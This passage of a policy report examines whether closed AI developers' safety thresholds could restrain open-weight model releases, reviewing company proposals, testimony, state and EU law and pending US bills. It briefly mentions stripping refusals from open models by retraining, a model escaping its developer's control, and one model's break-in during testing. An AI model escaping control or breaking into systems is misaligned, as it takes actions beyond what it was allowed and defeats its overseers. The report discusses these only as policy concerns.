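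Even if OpenAI invoked the clause, it would probably gain little freedom to publish weights. It could argue that a model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would barely change the overall risk. But it would still have to show that its safeguards were more protective than Z.ai's, which is hard for a downloadable model if users can remove both models' refusals. A durable safeguard would meet that condition. A less capable model might too, if OpenAI counted the missing ability as a safeguard, but it would be well behind the frontier.

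## Whether closed developers' thresholds would bind others

The fifth premise is that the thresholds bind the developers who would otherwise publish model weights. A framework binds only the company that wrote it, so its thresholds can restrain other developers only if a government imposes something similar or existing law gives them force. The relevant evidence is therefore what closed developers have asked governments to do and what the statutes now require.

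### What Anthropic has asked for

Dario Amodei testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, before any company had published a framework. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he proposed that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests during development and before release. He accepted that standards this strict might slow AI development substantially. He also warned that trained systems could reach adversaries through theft or "uncontrolled release", and that bad actors could repurpose open-source models if powerful enough ones became available.

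Amodei was more specific when senators asked him about open source. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he saw room for small and medium open models and thought the risks from those already released were fairly limited. But he objected to where the trend was leading, which he called "a very dangerous path". He allowed that someone might find a way to publish a model whose guardrails were harder to remove. He wanted to challenge the advocates of open release to solve that problem, which in effect put the burden of proof on the open developer.

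Anthropic's requests have varied in strength since then. According to a forum post summarising *Anthropic's recommendations to OSTP*, the White House science office, Anthropic proposed that the government require testing before deployment once models reached ASL-3, a level from Anthropic's own policy. This is the most direct link between a company threshold and a rule for everyone, but it would have required other companies only to have their models tested, not to adopt the safeguards Anthropic uses at that level. By July 2025 the company was asking mainly for transparency. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) quotes its view that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

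In June 2026 Anthropic returned to something like its 2023 position. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a proposal for legislation, would require large developers to test for four kinds of risk (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research) and to use independent evaluators. It also sets out ways an agency could block unsafe models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei took the US aviation regulator as his model, since aircraft have to pass technical inspections before they fly.

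Amodei gave his fullest account of Anthropic's position on open weights on 27 July 2026. At the time, the Trump administration was reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and Anthropic had not signed the July letter opposing restrictions. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

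His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks it doesn't matter for that danger whether the weights are public. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of these risks than closed ones. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

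He asked for three measures instead:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop the smuggling of chips.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release, with less capable ones exempt.

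Amodei wrote that whether open models pose more risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He thought the testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. He agreed with the July letter that open weights widen access, strengthen some kinds of competition and give customers more control. He did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted that tested too.

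Tests before release can show what a model can do and how easily its safeguards can be removed. They are much less able to show whether defenders or attackers will gain more, because that depends on how quickly people fix their systems and who chooses to use the model, so someone will still have to make a judgement after seeing the results.

Amodei's July statement is consistent with his 2023 testimony. In both, he didn't object to weaker open models, wanted strong ones tested, and left open the possibility of a technical solution. By 2026 he could cite the modular training research in support of that possibility. His denial that Anthropic ever sought a ban on open-weight models fits this record, but he has twice supported rules that could block the release of a particular open model if it failed a test.

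The chip and distillation measures could restrain open developers more than the testing would, and neither measure depends on a capability threshold. Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and with fewer chips they would train weaker models whether or not they published them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that advocates warn that treating distillation as intellectual property theft could restrict open-weight models in practice, including some developed independently.

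In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress, and Politico published it. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

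Safety advocates were angry. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) said the draft would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic soon said it would revise the bill, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The draft law's requirement that a risk be imminent would probably have favoured open developers, making it a poor way to shut out open models if Anthropic wanted to do that. The usual worry about published weights is that somebody will eventually retrain the model and do harm with it, and a judge could well decide that this is foreseeable but not imminent.

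### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has been more favourable to open release and vaguer about the rules it wants. On 31 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek had shaken the industry with a cheap open-weight model, Sam Altman answered questions on Reddit. Fortune's headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), quotes his best-known phrase, but the full answer, which Willison (2025) reproduces, is more guarded. Altman said he personally thought OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority. OpenAI published gpt-oss about six months later.

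In July 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. OpenAI had not explained how that would work. The spokesperson also said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and that it showed the need for a framework under which the United States could evaluate new models quickly, manage their risks and get the strongest tools to defenders. Axios presented these remarks as part of a common front with Anthropic against open models, but they don't support that reading, because a company can want a national framework without wanting it to rule out open models.

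Axios reports that OpenAI and Google at first abstained from the July letter, then signed it over the weekend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had spoken to journalists on 23 July, the day before the letter appeared. Forlini (2026) writes in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that he made clear he did not support a ban on Chinese models, but did not say so directly and kept repeating that OpenAI believed in access.

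OpenAI has also written a blueprint for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks, third-party audits and a condition on government purchases, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Until those methods exist, nobody can say whether an open-weight model near the frontier would meet the requirements.

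At the state level, OpenAI has asked for less than Anthropic. The two companies endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts frontier safety bill. The version Anthropic endorsed required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. According to Axios, the version OpenAI endorsed lacked these provisions.

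Google has said less publicly, though it signed the letter. Like OpenAI, it publishes the weights of smaller models, the Gemma series, and keeps its flagship Gemini models closed.

Of the three companies, then, only Anthropic has spelled out a legal power to block models that could reach an open release.

### A test that open models might always fail

The main objection to Anthropic's position is that a mandatory test that no open model could pass would effectively ban open models, which this report calls foreclosure. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the July statement ambiguous and thinks it leaves readers to draw that conclusion. He thinks it is acceptable for safety advocates to support good policies that incidentally harm open weights, but that they should admit the harm.

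*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the government should review open models on the same terms as closed ones. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. But he concedes that for the reviews to be effective, they must come with "a ban on dangerous AI models that have failed their assessments."

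None of the rules in Anthropic's June framework mention open weights, but several would affect open and closed releases differently. An agency could act if an assessment found that a developer's models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards. For a downloadable model, the result depends heavily on how the evaluator interprets "as deployed". The model might pass if the evaluator tested the published copy with its refusals in place, but fail if the evaluator retrained it first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

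The possible remedies would also affect hosted and open models unequally. In extreme cases, the agency could require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that regulators would need some power to recall models, because a model would sometimes pass its tests and later prove unsafe. A company that hosts its model can obey such an order, but no one can restrict access to files that people have already downloaded. The agency could therefore approve a hosted model despite some doubt and correct a mistake later, but it would have good reason to demand more certainty before an open release.

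Congress would need to rewrite two smaller provisions if it wanted to leave room for open weights. One would require developers to protect their weights against theft. As with the weight-security rules in company frameworks, it is unclear whether that duty ends when a company publishes the model. The other would require developers to report any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights within 15 days of discovering it. An open licence permits modification, so a copy with its refusals removed might not count as unauthorised, but a developer would want that settled before publishing a model.

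One of Anthropic's two answers to the objection is that weaker models are exempt. The June framework would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP (the basic arithmetic operations of training) and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable guess, the total was about 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the compute threshold. The framework would exempt universities and most start-ups. But the exemption is for models some way behind the frontier, so it does not answer the claim that open models would disappear *at* the frontier.

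Amodei gives the other answer, that testing should decide. This is fairer in some fields than in others. An open model might pass safety tests in biology if its developer had filtered out or deleted the dangerous knowledge, but a very capable one would probably fail them in hacking, because no comparable safeguard exists yet.

A predictable result does not make the test unfair. If a model fails because anyone could use it for a catastrophic attack, the rule has worked as intended. Advocates of open release would then have to argue that the benefits outweigh the danger, and the framework does not allow for that argument, because its grounds for blocking a model cover only risks and faulty evaluations. A legislator who shared their view could add a provision that weighs the benefits of openness, or set a high risk threshold, as the October draft did.

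Some proposals use testing to get more open models published. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American labs the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, the labs would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The think tank believes that a model can be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, but it describes the range of models that meet both requirements as narrow.

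### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. He says the company uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models as competitors. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that in August Sacks compared a possible AI regulator to the American offices that issue driving licences, which are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China adopted no such constraint. According to Sacks, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, but Sacks sees its power as a reason not to centralise it.

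Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to the exemptions. He also said he wanted rules that address the particular risks of open-weight models but still leave room for them. Kahn agrees with him about regulation in general. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though big chains probably find its food safety rules easier to follow.

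The restaurant comparison works against the version of the charge that concerns the cost of testing, since a rule can exempt small companies and large ones can pay. But an open developer may be unable to comply at any price. A restaurant that fails an inspection can clean its kitchen and reopen, whereas a company whose open model fails because people can remove the safeguards may have no remedy except to keep the model closed. A well-funded open developer such as Meta could afford evaluators and lawyers and still be unable to publish its model's weights.

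Security engineer Niels Provos (2026) argues in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that the June framework would turn Anthropic's existing safety teams, evaluators and reports from an expense into a legal condition for entering the market. Anthropic would benefit because open models undercut its prices. In July, Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charged $10 for Claude Fable 5.

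Provos acknowledges that the framework's financial limits might exempt Z.ai and Moonshot. He expects this to create pressure for a capability threshold, because otherwise two equally dangerous models could face different rules. Such a threshold would have to cover foreign open weights, and since nobody can recall a downloaded file, the government would have to restrict distribution, hosting or commercial use inside the United States. Law-abiding Americans would then lose access to the models while everyone else kept it. Provos overstates the text when he writes that Anthropic proposes to replace the computing limit with a capability test. The framework says only that a capability threshold may make sense as the cost of training dangerous models falls. Still, Amodei's July statement calls for testing all sufficiently capable models, which gives Provos's reading some support.

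Provos also thinks the restrictions are in the wrong place. Controlling access to a model helps only if access is scarce, and he argues that hacking ability has already spread. For biology, he cites a trial with 153 novices, in which 5.2% of those with a frontier model completed the core laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the two groups were about the same size, about four people with a model and five without completed the work, far too few to rule out a real effect in either direction. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Provos would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and harden computer systems, measures that work whichever model an attacker uses.

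He is right that these measures deserve more than they get, and Anthropic's framework also recommends some of them, but they are not a full substitute. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed far fewer simulated attacks than GPT-6 Astra did in a separate assessment, so the most advanced hacking abilities had apparently not yet spread to open models. Access to those abilities was still scarce enough that restricting it could make a difference.

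Anthropic's critics have commercial interests too. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, that Replit, a coding company that signed the July letter, builds its services on other people's models, and that OpenAI may have feared that the government would choose which models companies could offer. Her scepticism about all of them seems reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether their arguments are correct.

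Anthropic's proposals are better evidence of its aims, but that evidence is mixed. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models, though he admitted it would have protected American AI companies from competition. The June framework would bind Anthropic along with its largest rivals. On the other hand, Sacks attributes Anthropic's strict proposals to self-interest, and Hashim attributes its lenient October draft to the same motive. Since self-interest can be used to explain both, it does little to predict how either would affect open models, and the texts of the proposals are a better guide.

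### What the law requires of open-weight developers

The European Union has the most explicit rule on open models. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on their models. Free and open-source models are exempt if, according to The Next Web, their weights and information about their architecture and use are public, and their licence doesn't forbid commercial use or set limits on users. gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer, which use the Apache licence, should qualify. Muse Spark Open may not, because large companies need a separate agreement with Meta before they can offer it as a service.

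Models with systemic risk, which probably include any frontier release, do not get the exemption. Every developer, open or closed, must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. These duties make an open release at the frontier more expensive than a smaller one, but a company can meet them all and still publish the weights.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Provos, New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws come closer than the European exemption to giving company thresholds legal force, but they hold each company only to its own framework. If Meta's framework forbids the release of a high-risk model without adequate safeguards, Meta could break Californian law by publishing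 one. Anthropic's thresholds have no such effect on Meta. A company that wants to publish its weights can write a framework that allows it, if it is willing to defend that framework in public.

This gives a developer some reason to keep its promises vague, and it makes changes to a framework's wording more important than they look. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, it referred to a framework with a different name. If the new version was more permissive, that is the version the law would hold Meta to.

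The federal government has instead chosen a voluntary process. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop one in which developers give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. The details released in August covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the process would mostly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that industry executives thought skipping it was risky even though it was voluntary.

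In practice, an American company with a model that is very good at hacking can expect a government review if it hosts the model, but not if it gives the weights away. MacCarthy finds this absurd. He argues that after Muse Spark 1.1's break-in during testing, Meta's plan to publish the next version was no reason to examine it less carefully.

MacCarthy is less convincing about what the review would achieve. Critics say checking an open model's guardrails would be pointless because anyone can remove them. He answers that people can also remove a closed model's safety features, by fine-tuning or distillation. But a closed developer can refuse to offer fine-tuning or can monitor it, and an open developer can do neither. A better answer is that reviewers should test a retrained copy of the model, which would make the review useful for open models in particular.

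As of December 2026, the fifth premise is mostly false under American law. No federal or California rule requires an open-weight developer to meet a closed developer's threshold, and the one federal process for testing frontier models before release excludes open-weight models.

Congress could change that. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says three senators from both parties have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks. Two representatives introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The proposals differ in who could stop a release and on what grounds.

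| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | An agency, possibly only through the courts | Significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards, or missing or inadequate evaluations |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the limits for deaths, injuries or damage |
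| FRONTIER Act | The government | The model is dangerous |
| American AI Security Act | The government, after a review by the National Security Agency | The developer has not carried out the agency's recommendations |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to the gate that Sacks and Provos fear. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access before a first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and according to MeriTalk a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That clause addresses Sacks's complaint about queues, but it does not help an open developer whose model the agency examines on time and considers unsafe to publish.

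The rule on modified versions would also work badly for open models. A closed developer controls every version of its model, but thousands of people may fine-tune a published one. If each of them counted as a developer, the agency could not keep up, and most of them would not know they had a duty. If only the original company counted, the review would have to cover what everyone else might do with the weights, probably including worst-case fine-tuning.

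Any of these laws would apply most strongly to American companies. MacCarthy argues that the US government could also reach foreign models by forbidding the big cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to carry models that had failed a review. This would make a dangerous model harder to find and run, and would fully deter ordinary businesses from using it, but a capable attacker could still download it from a server abroad. Both he and Amodei therefore conclude that testing needs China's cooperation. For now, the rules most likely to restrain the leading Chinese open-weight developers are Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek's own policy and the proposed export controls, neither of which was written by an American closed developer.
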